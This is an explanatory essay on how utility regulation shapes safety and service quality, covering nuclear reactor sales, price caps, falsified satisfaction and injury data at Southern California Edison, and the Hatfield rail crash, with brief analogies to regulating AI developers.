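Utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent power companies. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that the operating performance of these reactors improved by 10% relative to the others, mainly because outages became shorter. At average wholesale prices, the extra electricity was worth $2.5 billion a year.

Before the sales, a utility's return on its reactor depended very little on how well the reactor ran, but afterward a reactor earned money only while it was producing power. The sales also left reactors with fewer owners. Few utilities had owned more than one or two, but three companies now controlled a third of the country's nuclear capacity. A company that refuels many reactors gets more practice at it, so consolidation might have shortened the outages even if prices had stayed regulated.

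Some of the gain could also reflect which reactors were sold rather than deregulation. Utilities may have been more willing to sell reactors that had been running badly, or buyers may have chosen those that seemed easiest to improve. Selection is less of a concern for plants that burn coal, oil or gas, because almost every state that required sales made utilities sell nearly all of those plants.

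### Nuclear safety

When utilities began to sell reactors, some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. The fear had some basis, because an owner who sells power at a market price has the same incentive to cut spending as one under a price cap. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested whether this happened by comparing changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept, adjusting for differences in size and technology.

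She counted several things that happen often enough to compare:

- "initiating events", mostly emergency shutdowns after a malfunction
- fires
- serious enforcement actions by the federal safety regulator
- the radiation dose that workers received

All of them fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The individual estimates are imprecise because even these events are uncommon, but they held up when she varied the method. The sold reactors also produced over 40 billion extra kilowatt-hours a year, so one might have expected more accidents.

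In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners took more care because shutdowns had become expensive. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24 million kilowatt-hours a day. If each sells for 4 cents more than its operating cost, the owner loses $960,000 for each day of a shutdown, or about $29 million a month. By contrast, a regulated utility may be able to charge its customers for replacement power. For the new owners, better maintenance would have improved both profits and safety.

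This explanation depends on the safety regulator. Federal safety rules applied to all the reactors before and after deregulation, and the regulator could close a reactor it considered unsafe. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules. She also doubts that it would hold for a reactor near the end of its life, since an owner with few future profits to lose may skip repairs. An AI developer would have a similar incentive to keep its models safe only if an unsafe model stopped earning money, because customers left or a regulator took it offline.

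Researchers disagree about whether safety improved. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Because the result depends on two years, it is weak evidence that safety improved, but it does not support the original fear that safety would get worse.

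The other measures also have weaknesses. For example, workers receive much of their radiation dose during outages, when they open and repair the reactor, so shorter outages could reduce the dose without making an accident any less likely.

The most important risk is a catastrophic release of radiation, which none of these measures captures directly. Suppose the chance of one is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The 48 sold reactors would then have about a 95% chance of avoiding such an accident for ten years, or about 91% if the new owners doubled the risk. Economists can't detect a change of that size by counting disasters, so they have to assume that small failures and large ones rise and fall together. That is plausible for neglected maintenance, which causes both. It is less plausible for protection against rare events such as floods, because an owner could cut that protection for years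 without causing an emergency shutdown.

A catastrophe would also cost the public far more than it would cost the owner, because the law limits the owner's liability. Lost sales give an owner a reason to prevent faults that shut down a reactor for a month, but not enough reason to prevent a disaster whose damage would be many times what the owner is worth.

### Lower costs and higher prices

*Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices* (MacKay and Mercadal, 2022) uses detailed records of electricity transactions to test supporters' expectation that deregulation would lower prices by lowering costs. It finds that costs fell modestly in deregulated markets, but prices rose because sellers increased their markups, the gap between their prices and their costs. For example, if a power company cuts its cost from 5 cents to 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour and raises its price from 6 cents to 6.3, its customers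 pay more even though it has become more efficient.

In the new markets, regulators no longer use rate cases to pass an owner's savings on to customers. A plant that becomes cheaper to run lowers the market price only if its bid sets that price or if it leads rivals to bid lower. Electricity is also hard to store, so when demand is high, a company with several plants can sometimes raise the price by holding one of them back.

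Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?* questions this explanation and stresses how much the deregulated states differ. After its crisis, California returned many decisions to regulated utilities, while Texas has competition among power plants and among the retailers that sell to households. An average across such different systems may not describe any of them well. If MacKay and Mercadal are right, though, customers under rate-of-return regulation paid for some waste but still paid less than unregulated owners later charged them.

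## Results of price caps and performance targets for quality and safety

Under a price cap, a company can raise its profit by letting its service get worse. After American telephone companies moved to caps or similar schemes, they repaired faults more slowly but connected new customers faster. American electricity distributors that made the same move took longer to restore power unless their regulator had set a quality standard. Many regulators now reward or penalize companies based on measured results, such as outages or injuries, but this helps only if the results are reported honestly. One California utility collected $48 million in rewards for customer satisfaction and worker safety before its regulator found that the data were false.

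### Telephone companies

In the 1990s American states moved their local telephone companies away from rate-of-return regulation at different times, so economists can compare companies under different rules. *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) makes this comparison using service records from 1991 to 2002. It covers price regulation and earnings sharing, under which a company splits profits above a certain level with its customers.

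Ai and colleagues found that both alternatives were associated with faster installation, fewer reports of trouble and more satisfied customers. But companies also missed more of their installation appointments and took longer to fix faults. The table gives the approximate size of two of these effects for a company facing average local competition, calculated from the estimates in the paper's technical appendix.

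| Change compared with rate-of-return regulation | Earnings sharing | Price regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to install a household line | −0.6 working days | −0.8 working days |
| Time to install a business line | −0.4 working days | −0.4 working days |
| Time to fix a household fault | +5.1 hours | +2.0 hours |
| Time to fix a business fault | +2.9 hours | +0.2 hours |

Companies kept almost 99% of their appointments with households, and price regulation lowered that share by only about 0.3 percentage points.

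The pattern fits Spence's argument that a firm with a fixed price improves quality only where doing so brings in sales. A new line earns money as soon as the company installs it, but a customer with a broken line usually keeps paying the monthly charge.

Under rate-of-return regulation, companies fixed household faults faster where they had more local competitors, but the amount of competition made almost no difference to repair speed under price regulation.

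The figures in the table are not adjusted for the states' reasons for choosing a scheme. For example, a state with poor telephone service might have been quicker to try something new. To deal with this, Ai and colleagues predicted each state's choice from factors such as the governor's party and the commission chairman's salary, and used the predictions in place of the actual choices. Fewer effects were then statistically significant. The predictions matched the actual choices very closely, so the adjustment may have removed little of the bias.

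*The Impact of State Incentive Regulation on the U.S. Telecommunications Industry* (Ai and Sappington, 2002) found that telephone companies modernised their networks more under price caps than under rate-of-return regulation. This is some evidence against the fear that a company will neglect its network if it can't earn a guaranteed return on it. But some companies had promised to modernise in exchange for the cap, so those promises may explain the difference. *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality* (Sappington, 2003) reviewed earlier American studies and found that some aspects of service improved under incentive regulation while others got worse.

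### Electricity distributors

Regulators usually measure the reliability of a power network by how often the average customer loses power in a year and for how many minutes in total. Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka used both measures in a 2010 study of 78 large American utilities in 23 states from 1993 to 1999. Customers of utilities under incentive regulation didn't lose power more often, but they went without it for longer. The extra time without power largely disappeared where the regulator had also set explicit quality standards.

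Staffing is a plausible explanation. The number of outages depends mostly on the condition of equipment and trees, which worsens over years, while the time it takes to restore power depends on how many repair crews are on call. A utility that dismisses crews saves money immediately. The finding about standards is less certain because regulators chose which utilities would have them, and a commission that sets a standard may also watch its utilities closely in other ways.

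Quality standards backed by financial incentives also seem to have helped in Latin America and the Caribbean. *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 distributors between 2003 and 2019. After regulators introduced the incentives, the yearly time without power fell by an average of 40% and the number of outages by 45%. These averages suggest that outages became much rarer but that each one lasted about as long as before. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, as countries invested in their grids.

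By contrast, Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (2009) reports that reliability declined in Ontario after ten years of incentive regulation. This is weaker evidence than the comparison across American utilities, because a decline in one province could have other causes, such as ageing equipment or bad weather.

### How a performance target works

To set a performance target, a regulator has to choose what to measure, what result to expect, and how much to pay for better results and charge for worse ones. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008) describes a typical scheme, which the commission set up for Southern California Edison in 1996.

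For customer satisfaction, the metric came from a telephone survey. It was the percentage of customers who gave Edison one of the top two scores, 5 or "5+", averaged over four kinds of service. The baseline was 64%. Around it was a dead band of 3 points either way, in which Edison neither gained nor lost, since a small change could be due to chance. Above the dead band,

reward = $2 million × (score − 67)

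with a ceiling of $10 million a year. The penalties mirrored the rewards.

| Customers giving a top score | Payment to Edison |
|---|---|
| 58% | −$6 million |
| 62% | None |
| 68% | $2 million |
| 70% | $6 million |
| 72% or more | $10 million |

An average can hide a bad result in one area, so Edison would lose its reward and could owe a penalty if any of the four services scored below 56%. It would also lose the reward if more than 10% of customers gave one of the bottom two scores.

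The size of the reward matters as much as the target. In the earlier example of the winter power cut, a company refused to spend $20 a year per home on prevention that each household valued at $30, because it would have recovered only $5 from extra sales. A reward of $16 per home would make prevention profitable and leave each household $14 better off. A reward of $30 would also work, but the company would get the whole benefit. To set the right reward, the regulator has to know both what customers want and what it costs to provide, and the company has a reason to exaggerate the cost. *Regulating Service Quality* (Sappington, 2005) surveys the methods that regulators of electricity, telephones and water use to deal with this problem.

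Regulators must also decide when to update the baseline. Edison's injury target started at 13.0 per 200,000 hours worked, based on its record from 1987 to 1993. The commission later recalculated it from the latest seven years, which lowered it to 9.8 in 2002 and 8.6 in 2003. Updating the baseline means customers stop paying for old improvements, but it also gives the company less reason to improve, since a good year makes its later targets harder to meet.

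### Falsified satisfaction scores at Southern California Edison

Edison's planners design new electrical connections and deal with the customers who need them. About half of the company's 250 or so planners took a retirement offer in 1996, just before construction in California picked up. The company replaced them slowly, often with people who had little technical training. Satisfaction scores were 20% to 30% higher from 1997 to 2000 than before, though these changes should have lowered them.

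Managers had told planners to "sell the survey". Planners gave customers mugs and golf balls printed with a slogan about 5+ service, and told them that a score below 5 counted as a failure. Some planners who expected a bad review deleted or scrambled the customer's telephone number so that the survey company couldn't call, or replaced it with the number of a relative or colleague. Meter readers didn't need to falsify anything, because the survey covered only customers they had picked by pressing a button on their handheld devices.

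In March 2003 an Edison executive received an anonymous letter about the false telephone numbers. The company's auditors concluded that any problems were inadvertent. A second letter, in November, accused managers of encouraging the practice, and Edison hired outside lawyers. It reported the matter to the commission in March 2004. The company's investigation found deliberate misconduct by at least 36 people.

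Edison and the commission disagreed about how much the cheating had changed the scores. Edison found only nine surveys in which an employee had answered in a customer's place, and argued that the false numbers were too few to affect its rewards. The commission gave more weight to the many employees who said the practice was common, and to the rise in scores after so many experienced planners had left. This is persuasive evidence that the cheating raised the scores, but it gives little indication of how much. The commission itself said that nobody could reconstruct the true scores.

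### Unreported injuries

The commission also rewarded Edison for having few injuries. The metric combined injuries that employers must record by law with minor ones that needed only first aid.

| | 1997 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| First-aid cases reported | 511 | 72 |
| More serious injuries reported | 702 | 299 |
| Total | 1,213 | 371 |

These figures should have looked wrong to anyone who knew the subject, because minor injuries normally far outnumber serious ones. The commission's staff cited a rule of thumb of 300 minor accidents for every 29 serious injuries. Edison had no system for collecting all its first-aid cases. Its 2002 total of 72 omitted 185 cases from a single site, Mohave.

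The records of serious injuries were unreliable too. Edison's year-end figures for 1998 showed an 8% fall, but its own auditors found more than 100 missing cases, which turned the fall into a rise of at least 4%. Some supervisors discouraged reports, and some workers saw their own doctors or took sick leave to keep an injury out of the records. At the San Onofre nuclear plant, safety managers recorded work injuries as having happened at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison argues for lower fine*.

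Edison paid its staff bonuses for meeting safety goals, and many depended on the whole group's record, so a worker who reported a sprained wrist could cost colleagues money. The company's investigators concluded that the bonuses had contributed significantly to underreporting, especially of less severe injuries. Some workers kept quiet for other reasons, such as wanting to tough it out or fearing punishment for the unsafe act that had hurt them.

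Edison might have passed an honest test even with the missing cases counted. Its roughly 12,000 employees would work about 24 million hours a year, so the 371 cases it reported for 2002 come to about 3 per 200,000 hours. Adding Mohave's 185 cases raises the rate to between 4 and 5, still well below that year's baseline of 9.8. The baseline was also too low, because Edison had missed first-aid cases in the years used to set it. The commission therefore rejected its staff's request for the maximum safety penalties as too speculative.

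The lost information may have done more harm than the undeserved rewards. Reports of minor injuries can alert a company to a hazard before it kills someone, but Edison's bonuses gave workers a reason not to report such injuries. An AI developer rewarded for having few safety incidents would likewise have less reason to look for them.

### What the commission ordered

In September 2008 the commission imposed penalties that it put at $146 million, itemised in a press release by the CPUC (2008).

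| Order | Satisfaction | Worker safety | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rewards already paid | $28 million | $20 million | |
| Give up rewards not yet paid | $20 million | $15 million | |
| Refund money collected for staff bonuses | | | $32.7 million |
| Fine | | | $30 million |

Apart from legal costs and harm to its reputation, only the fine left Edison worse off than if it had never had the scheme. Suppose a company could collect $48 million in rewards by cheating but, if caught, would have to return the money and pay a $30 million fine. It would expect to gain from cheating unless it thought the chance of being caught was above about 60%. Edison's scheme had run for six years before the first anonymous letter.

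The commission had ended the broader scheme in 2004. CPUC's *Decision Adopting the Performance-Based Ratemaking Phase 2 Settlement Agreement* (2009) then approved a settlement of the remaining issues. Edison credited customers with another $4 million and promised not to propose new rewards for customer satisfaction or worker safety until after its 2015 rate-case cycle. It kept $8 million it had earned for reliable service from 1997 to 2000.

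### Rewards for nuclear output

Even when performance is measured accurately, a company can also take dangerous steps to improve it. In the 1980s many American states began to reward or penalise utilities according to how much electricity their nuclear reactors produced. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates reactor safety, worried that a utility might rush repairs or keep a reactor running when it should shut down.

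In a final policy statement, *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1991), the NRC singled out sharp thresholds, where narrowly missing a target costs the owner a large sum, and short measuring periods.

Suppose a state expects a reactor to produce at least 70% of its maximum output over a year, and charges the owner $20 million if it falls short. In December the reactor is on track for 70.5% when operators find a leaking valve. A three-day shutdown would lower the year's figure by 0.8 points, to 69.7%, and cost the owner $20 million. If the state instead charged $1 million for each point below 70%, the same shutdown would cost about $300,000. If the state used a three-year average, the shutdown would lower the figure by less than 0.3 points.

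The NRC recommended setting a wide range of output that would bring neither reward nor penalty, and suggested averaging output over three or four years. A utility that skips maintenance is more likely to suffer the resulting breakdown within a longer period, so safety and output conflict less. Pacific Gas and Electric argued similarly for the arrangement at its Diablo Canyon plant, under which it bore the risk of equipment failures and long shutdowns for 28 years.

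The NRC also objected to schemes that paid utilities according to its own safety ratings. Its inspectors used the ratings to start discussions of a plant's problems. The NRC feared that if money depended on the ratings, managers would focus on raising them and choose quick fixes over the ones that did most for safety. The same could happen if a regulator paid AI developers according to their scores on safety tests.

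The NRC was warning about the schemes' incentives and had no evidence that they had caused harm. It believed they had little influence on safety at the time. Its chairman, Kenneth Carr, thought the policy statement was unnecessary, according to a memorandum by the NRC's secretary, *Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation and Associated Monitoring Activities* (Chilk, 1990). State commissions told the NRC that sensible schemes didn't endanger the public, while many utilities, which stood to pay the penalties, wanted the NRC to discourage the schemes.

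Hausman found no sign that safety got worse when utilities later sold reactors to new owners, which is mildly reassuring. But those owners lost money steadily for each day of a shutdown, rather than facing a sudden large loss if they missed a year-end target.

### Britain's RIIO

Britain's older price caps left companies with a reason to prefer equipment to staff, because the regulator treated capital costs separately from operating costs, as Schrimpf explains in lecture slides on regulated networks.

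Ofgem, the energy regulator, replaced this system with RIIO, short for "revenue = incentives + innovation + outputs". It first applied RIIO to gas networks and electricity transmission in 2013 and to local electricity networks in 2015. Ofgem sets an allowance for each company's total spending, and the company and its customers share any saving or overspend. The company must also deliver agreed outputs, such as reliable supply and quick connections, some of which carry rewards and penalties. For safety, Ofgem has relied mainly on the legal requirements of the separate safety regulator.

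The main protection against capital bias is an accounting rule:

addition to rate base = fixed share × total spending

If 70% of a company's spending goes into its rate base, then spending $100 million adds $70 million to the rate base, whether the money goes to power lines or wages. The company recovers the rest from customers straight away.

The rule changes the choice in the earlier example, where inspection crews costing $60 million would prevent as many fires as $100 million of buried lines. Suppose the regulator allows $100 million for the job and lets the company keep half of any saving. As before, the allowed return, s, is 2 percentage points above the cost of capital, r, and the company recovers its rate base over 20 years.

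| Company's gain | Buried lines | Crews |
|---|---|---|
| Rate-of-return regulation | $21 million | None |
| RIIO-style rule | $15 million | $29 million |

Using the crews, the cheaper method, is now more profitable for the company. It keeps $20 million of the $40 million saving. It also earns about $9 million in returns, because 70% of the $60 million it spent is added to its rate base even though it built nothing.

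RIIO therefore removes the direct reward for choosing equipment over people as long as both come out of the same allowance, but some spending doesn't. In gas distribution, for instance, Ofgem has put a larger share of the cost of replacing old mains into the rate base than of other spending. It also bases the fixed share on how much each company expects to build, so a company that plans more construction can get a higher share next time.

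Companies still gain from a large allowance under this rule. If a company persuades Ofgem that a $100 million job will cost $120 million, it keeps half of the difference. In 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending in Britain, concluded that electricity networks had provided good service under the first RIIO settlements but had cost customers more than they should have. Ofgem had set budgets too high and targets too low, and had fixed them for eight years.

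Nobody has measured the effect on capital bias well. Ofgem changed the rules for every company in an industry at once, leaving no similar British companies for comparison. It had also started treating most of the electricity distributors' spending alike in 2010, so simply comparing the years before and after RIIO would miss part of the effect.

The latest settlement covers gas networks and electricity transmission from April 2026 to March 2031. Local electricity networks remain under an earlier settlement until 2028. Ofgem initially approved about £28 billion of spending, including £10.3 billion for electricity transmission, and expects to add much more as projects become ready. Britain needs new lines to connect wind farms, so a rising rate base over these years won't by itself show that the bias has returned.

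### Hawaii

Hawaii has combined a limit on revenue with performance targets since June 2021. The state's utility commission lets Hawaiian Electric's basic revenue rise each year by inflation less a small discount for customers, over a period originally set at five years. The company can earn rewards for things like connecting rooftop solar panels quickly. For outages it faces only penalties, which begin when its record is worse than its average over the previous ten years by more than one standard deviation, a measure of how much the results normally vary from year to year.

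In August 2023, two years into the scheme, a fire destroyed most of the town of Lahaina and killed 102 people. Investigators concluded that it started when a broken Hawaiian Electric power line was re-energised in high winds. None of the company's financial targets measured fire risk, and it had no programme for shutting off power in dangerous weather. The scheme probably didn't cause this neglect, because the poles and the dry grass around them had been a hazard for years under the old rules. But a company could meet every outage target in an ordinary year and still be unprepared for a fire like this one.

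## An accident examined: Railtrack and the Hatfield derailment

On 17 October 2000 a cracked rail shattered under an express train near Hatfield, north of London, and four passengers died. The track belonged to Railtrack, a private company under a price cap, and people at the company and its maintenance contractor had known about the cracks for months. Railtrack was spending more on its network than the regulator had assumed, so the accident is weaker evidence than it first seems for the theory that price caps lead companies to neglect safety. There is better evidence that Railtrack's staff knew too little engineering to supervise the contractors. After Railtrack collapsed, its successor spent more than twice as much on maintenance and renewal, and the regulator judged it far less efficient than the best railways in Europe.

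### How Railtrack earned its money

In April 1994 the British government moved the tracks, signals, bridges and stations of British Rail, the state railway, into a new company called Railtrack, which it sold to investors in 1996. The government split British Rail into about a hundred companies in all (Nash, 2002, *Regulatory reform in rail transport*). Twenty-five of them ran passenger trains under franchises. Railtrack ran no trains, and contractors did all its maintenance and renewal.

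Train operators paid Railtrack access charges for using the network. According to the National Audit Office's *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network* (2000), these came to £2.3 billion in 1998–99, about 90% of the company's income. Taxpayers indirectly paid much of this, because the operators received £1.5 billion in subsidies.

The Office of the Rail Regulator set Railtrack's charges in 1995 for the years to 2001. A separate body, the Health and Safety Executive, regulated safety. *The role of incentives in the GB rail industry* (Palmer and Newbery, 2006) describes the usual British method, in which the regulator calculates a revenue requirement much as an American commission does, but using costs forecast several years ahead. According to the economist John Kay, the regulator at Railtrack's last review valued the rate base using the price at which the government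 had sold the company. The regulator allowed a return, s, of 8% above inflation, the highest in any such review.

The 1995 charges were supposed to cover renewals in "modern equivalent form", which meant replacing each worn-out asset with a modern one that could do the same job. But the regulator didn't specify what work Railtrack should do or what condition the network should be in afterwards. The prospectus for the 1996 sale did project total spending of £10.5 billion on maintenance and renewal between 1995 and 2001, or about £1.7 billion a year.

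Since the charges didn't depend on what Railtrack spent, it could profit by postponing work. At an 8% return, putting off a £1 million renewal for two years is worth about £143,000 to shareholders. They would gain much more if the regulator included the same renewal in the next set of charges, because customers would then pay for it twice.

Railtrack earned little from extra traffic. On average, only 8% of a franchised passenger operator's charge varied with the number of trains it ran. Another 37% covered the capacity the operator needed, 43% a share of the network's common costs, and 12% stations and depots. Palmer and Newbery think the charge for wear was too low, so an extra train could do more damage to the track than its operator paid for.

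Under its contracts with the operators, Railtrack also earned a bonus when it caused less delay than in 1995–96 and paid a penalty when it caused more. It earned bonuses every year from 1996–97 to 1998–99, including £25 million in the last. The regulator then demanded a 12.7% cut in delays for 1999–2000 and threatened a fine of £4 million for each percentage point by which Railtrack fell short. In March 2000 the company expected to achieve a 10% cut, which would have meant a fine of about £11 million.

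### The warnings

The figures for broken rails and cancellations below come from the National Audit Office, and those for traffic from Nash.

| | 1995–96 | 1998–99 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rails | 750 | 937 | +25% |
| Passenger traffic (billion passenger-kilometres) | 30.0 | 36.3 | +21% |
| Freight traffic (billion tonne-kilometres) | 13.3 | 17.3 | +30% |
| Passenger trains cancelled because of maintenance and renewal problems | 41,500 | 20,500 | −51% |

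The number of broken rails rose at about the same rate as traffic. Railtrack blamed the increase in freight and denied that it was neglecting the network. The explanation is plausible, but rails that carry more trains need replacing sooner, and Railtrack's charges gave it little extra money to do that. Meanwhile, Railtrack earned bonuses for reducing delays, and those caused by maintenance and renewal problems fell by 26%.

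The condition of the track is harder to blame on private ownership. The share of track in satisfactory condition or better fell from 90% in 1994 to 87% in 1996, the year of the sale, and had recovered to 89% by 1998. The regulator did nothing about the decline until 1998, when Railtrack agreed with him to restore the track to its 1994 condition by 2001.

The warnings became more specific in 1999. After an increase in broken rails in the Severn Tunnel, the Health and Safety Executive ordered Railtrack to replace the track there and to run trains more slowly until it had done so. Tom Winsor became Rail Regulator in July, and in August his office told the company to reduce the number of broken rails significantly.

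In April 2000, six months before the crash, the National Audit Office reported that the regulator couldn't tell whether Railtrack was looking after the network. The regulator had no agreed programme of work to check against, and not all the important figures were independently verified. Contractors and local offices had records of the assets, but Railtrack couldn't combine them into a national picture. The company thought the regulator should concentrate on performance, such as delays and how smoothly trains ran. The auditors replied that some assets, including bridges and signals, can deteriorate badly before performance suffers.

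Railtrack also wanted to start replacing assets, particularly signalling, when their condition required it rather than in large batches according to age. This could save money without reducing safety if the company knew what condition its assets were in, but the regulator doubted that it did.

### The cracked rail

The rail at Hatfield failed from rolling contact fatigue, in which the pressure of passing wheels gradually cracks the steel. Kemp explains in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* that such a crack grows slowly at first, then speeds up once it reaches the rail's core, because the way makers cool a rail leaves its outer layer compressed and its core under tension. British Rail's researchers had studied the problem in the 1970s, and a letter of December 1999 warned that Railtrack's standard was not enough to guard against it.

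Accounts differ about when the cracks at Hatfield were discovered, but even the later date left Railtrack plenty of time to act. Bradley, in *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era*, dates their discovery to 11 months before the crash. The World Socialist Web Site (2001), a partisan source describing a draft report leaked to the Financial Times, puts it two years before and mentions a proposal to replace the track within six months. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report* also gives two years, as a finding of the rail industry's own inquiry.

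The company planned to replace the rail in November 2000. According to an opinion piece from the Evatt Foundation, the work would probably have happened much sooner if Railtrack and the engineers had been able to agree on a time during the busy summer. Railtrack could have slowed trains on the curve until the rail was replaced, but Nash notes that it imposed no speed restriction.

On 17 October the 12:10 from London to Leeds reached the curve at 115 miles an hour. The outer rail broke into pieces, and the train left the track and ran on for about a kilometre. The buffet car hit two of the structures that hold up the overhead wires. The four people who died were all in that car, and more than 70 others were injured.

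According to the official investigation's final report, published in 2006 and quoted by Kemp, the immediate cause of the derailment was the fracture of a rail that already had many fatigue cracks. The investigators found two underlying causes. Balfour Beatty, the maintenance contractor, had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty's work.

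### Did the price cap cause the crash?

If the cap was to blame, we would expect Railtrack to have spent less than the charges allowed for, and to have left the rail in place because replacing it cost too much.

Railtrack's total spending is evidence against underinvestment. The regulator worried at first that the company was spending too little, but by March 2000 Railtrack expected to spend £750 million more than the £10.5 billion in the prospectus. In a summary of its report, the National Audit Office adds that Railtrack was spending more than anyone had forecast when the regulator set the charges in 1995. A shortage of money doesn't explain the delay at Hatfield very well either, since Railtrack had already decided to replace the rail.

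The shortage of new track also began long before the cap. The National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004) shows that track replacement had been declining for 15 years before the crash. British Rail had estimated that the network needed about 800 kilometres of new track a year to stay in the same condition, which would mean replacing each stretch of the roughly 30,000 kilometres in use about every 37 years. In most years the railway laid less than 800 kilometres, so Railtrack inherited a good deal of old track from a state company.

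The cap may still be partly to blame. The forecasts may have been too low, because in 1995 nobody understood well what the network needed, and traffic then grew faster than expected. If so, Railtrack could have spent more than forecast and still done too little. Kemp goes further, arguing that privatisation rested on a business model that could never have paid for the necessary maintenance. Railtrack may also have spent money on the wrong things. Mercer, a consultancy that interviewed people across the industry for the government, found that managers had concentrated on commercial projects such as property development and had not properly compared the costs and benefits of different repairs.

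A fixed price may have done more harm in Railtrack's contracts with its maintenance companies. A contractor received the same sum however much work it did, and the contracts were "closed book", so Railtrack had little idea what work it was getting for its money. Contractors therefore had the incentive to cut quality that economists associate with price caps, and Railtrack couldn't check the result. The official finding against Balfour Beatty is consistent with such an incentive but doesn't prove that the company neglected the curve to save money.

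### Rival explanations

The delay payments fit the details of the case better than the cap does. A track owner loses money every day that it slows trains on a busy main line or closes the line for repairs, but a cracked rail costs it nothing unless the rail breaks. If a speed restriction at Hatfield had cost £10,000 a day in delay payments, Railtrack would have paid about £3.3 million over 11 months to guard against a break that might never happen. The Health and Safety Executive had already warned the company not to reduce delays by cutting safety margins. After the crash, Railtrack's chief executive, Gerald Corbett, told members of Parliament that "there is a conflict between performance and safety", according to the Evatt Foundation.

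This is still circumstantial evidence. Corbett was describing a general conflict, not a decision to let trains run fast over a rail known to be dangerous. The regulator evidently didn't think the payments were too high, because he doubled them in his next review. It made sense to charge Railtrack for delays, since passengers lose time when trains run slowly, but Railtrack faced no equally prompt charge for taking safety risks.

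The official investigation found the most direct evidence for the loss of engineering knowledge. Many of British Rail's engineers had gone to the contractors, whose work Railtrack was supposed to check through audits. One of the managers responsible for standards in the area told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety," although his job description required excellent knowledge of both. Another manager said that discussions of track work were too technical for him to follow. Managers without this knowledge could check that a contractor had completed its paperwork, but couldn't judge whether a rail was safe. A parliamentary committee called Railtrack's management of its contractors a "woeful" failure, according to the trade magazine Building, and recommended that the company employ the maintenance workers itself.

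Kemp puts more weight on how the government divided the industry. Rails crack partly because of the trains that run on them. The coaches in the crash had suspensions more than twice as stiff as the previous generation's, by the measure that affects how well wheels follow a curve. Stiffer suspensions push harder on the rail. Greasing the wheels reduces the force, but after privatisation it was unclear whether the train operator or Railtrack was responsible for doing so, and many of the greasing devices did not work. No single company had to weigh the design of trains against the life of the track. Kemp had been engineering director of the company that designed the locomotive, so he has some interest in spreading the blame. He concedes that British Rail never included this kind of fatigue in its specifications for trains, so the weakness existed before the break-up.

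Railtrack also had no reliable register of its assets, so it didn't know how many other rails were in the same state and couldn't rank its repairs by urgency. The lack of a register doesn't explain the failure at Hatfield itself, where people knew about the cracks and had planned to replace the rail.

Weak oversight made all these problems harder to notice. Because the regulator had little information about the network's condition, he watched Railtrack's spending instead, and by 1999 the spending looked about right. A regulator who checked only how much an AI developer spent on safety could be misled in the same way.

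Railtrack's failure to supervise its contractors is well established, and the delay payments are a plausible reason why nobody slowed the trains. The price cap gave the company a reason to postpone work in general, but there is no good evidence that it delayed replacement of the rail that broke.

### Accident rates after privatisation

A single crash can't show whether privatisation made the railway more dangerous. *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) tested this with records of almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003. Under British Rail, every main type of accident had become less common per kilometre travelled by trains. Evans extended those trends beyond 1993 and compared them with the accidents that actually occurred.

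The comparison is demanding, because the railway had to keep getting safer just to match the earlier trend. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) reports that the rate of fatal collisions and derailments in Britain fell by 5.5% a year over the whole period, or more than 40% in a decade. The privatised railway did better than the earlier trend for every type of accident. It did worse on one measure, the number of people killed in collisions and derailments, because of a single very severe collision at Ladbroke Grove in 1999. Evans found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway less safe. BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007) reports his estimate that about 150 more people would have died if the earlier trends had continued. The rail analyst Christian Wolmar replied that privatisation had contributed to crashes.

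Both could be right, because the new arrangements may have helped to cause the crash at Hatfield while other kinds of accident became rarer. Track failures also cause only a small share of fatal accidents. Among 167 fatal collisions and derailments with a known cause in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland from 1990 to 2010, Evans attributes 23 to failures of track or other infrastructure and 61 to trains that passed a red signal. A railway could therefore let its track decay for years while its overall accident rate improved. Evans's figures are good evidence against the claim that privatisation made rail travel more dangerous overall, but they are little help in judging whether Railtrack was looking after its rails.

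### Speed restrictions and collapse

After the crash, Railtrack looked for similar cracks and found them all over the network. Two days after the derailment it imposed 81 emergency speed restrictions on main lines, according to Railway Gazette, and the total eventually passed 1,800.

| | Long-distance trains | All trains |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2000 | 80.1% | 87.2% |
| October–December 2000 | 47.9% | 63.1% |
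| January–March 2001 | 59.9% | 76.8% |
| July–September 2001 | 70.7% | 79.1% |

Severe floods that autumn caused some of the disruption. But the government, the regulator and the Health and Safety Executive all thought that Railtrack might have overreacted by imposing too many speed restrictions and keeping them too long. Railtrack didn't know which rails were dangerous, and its managers feared prosecution if another one broke. With better records, it could have slowed fewer trains.

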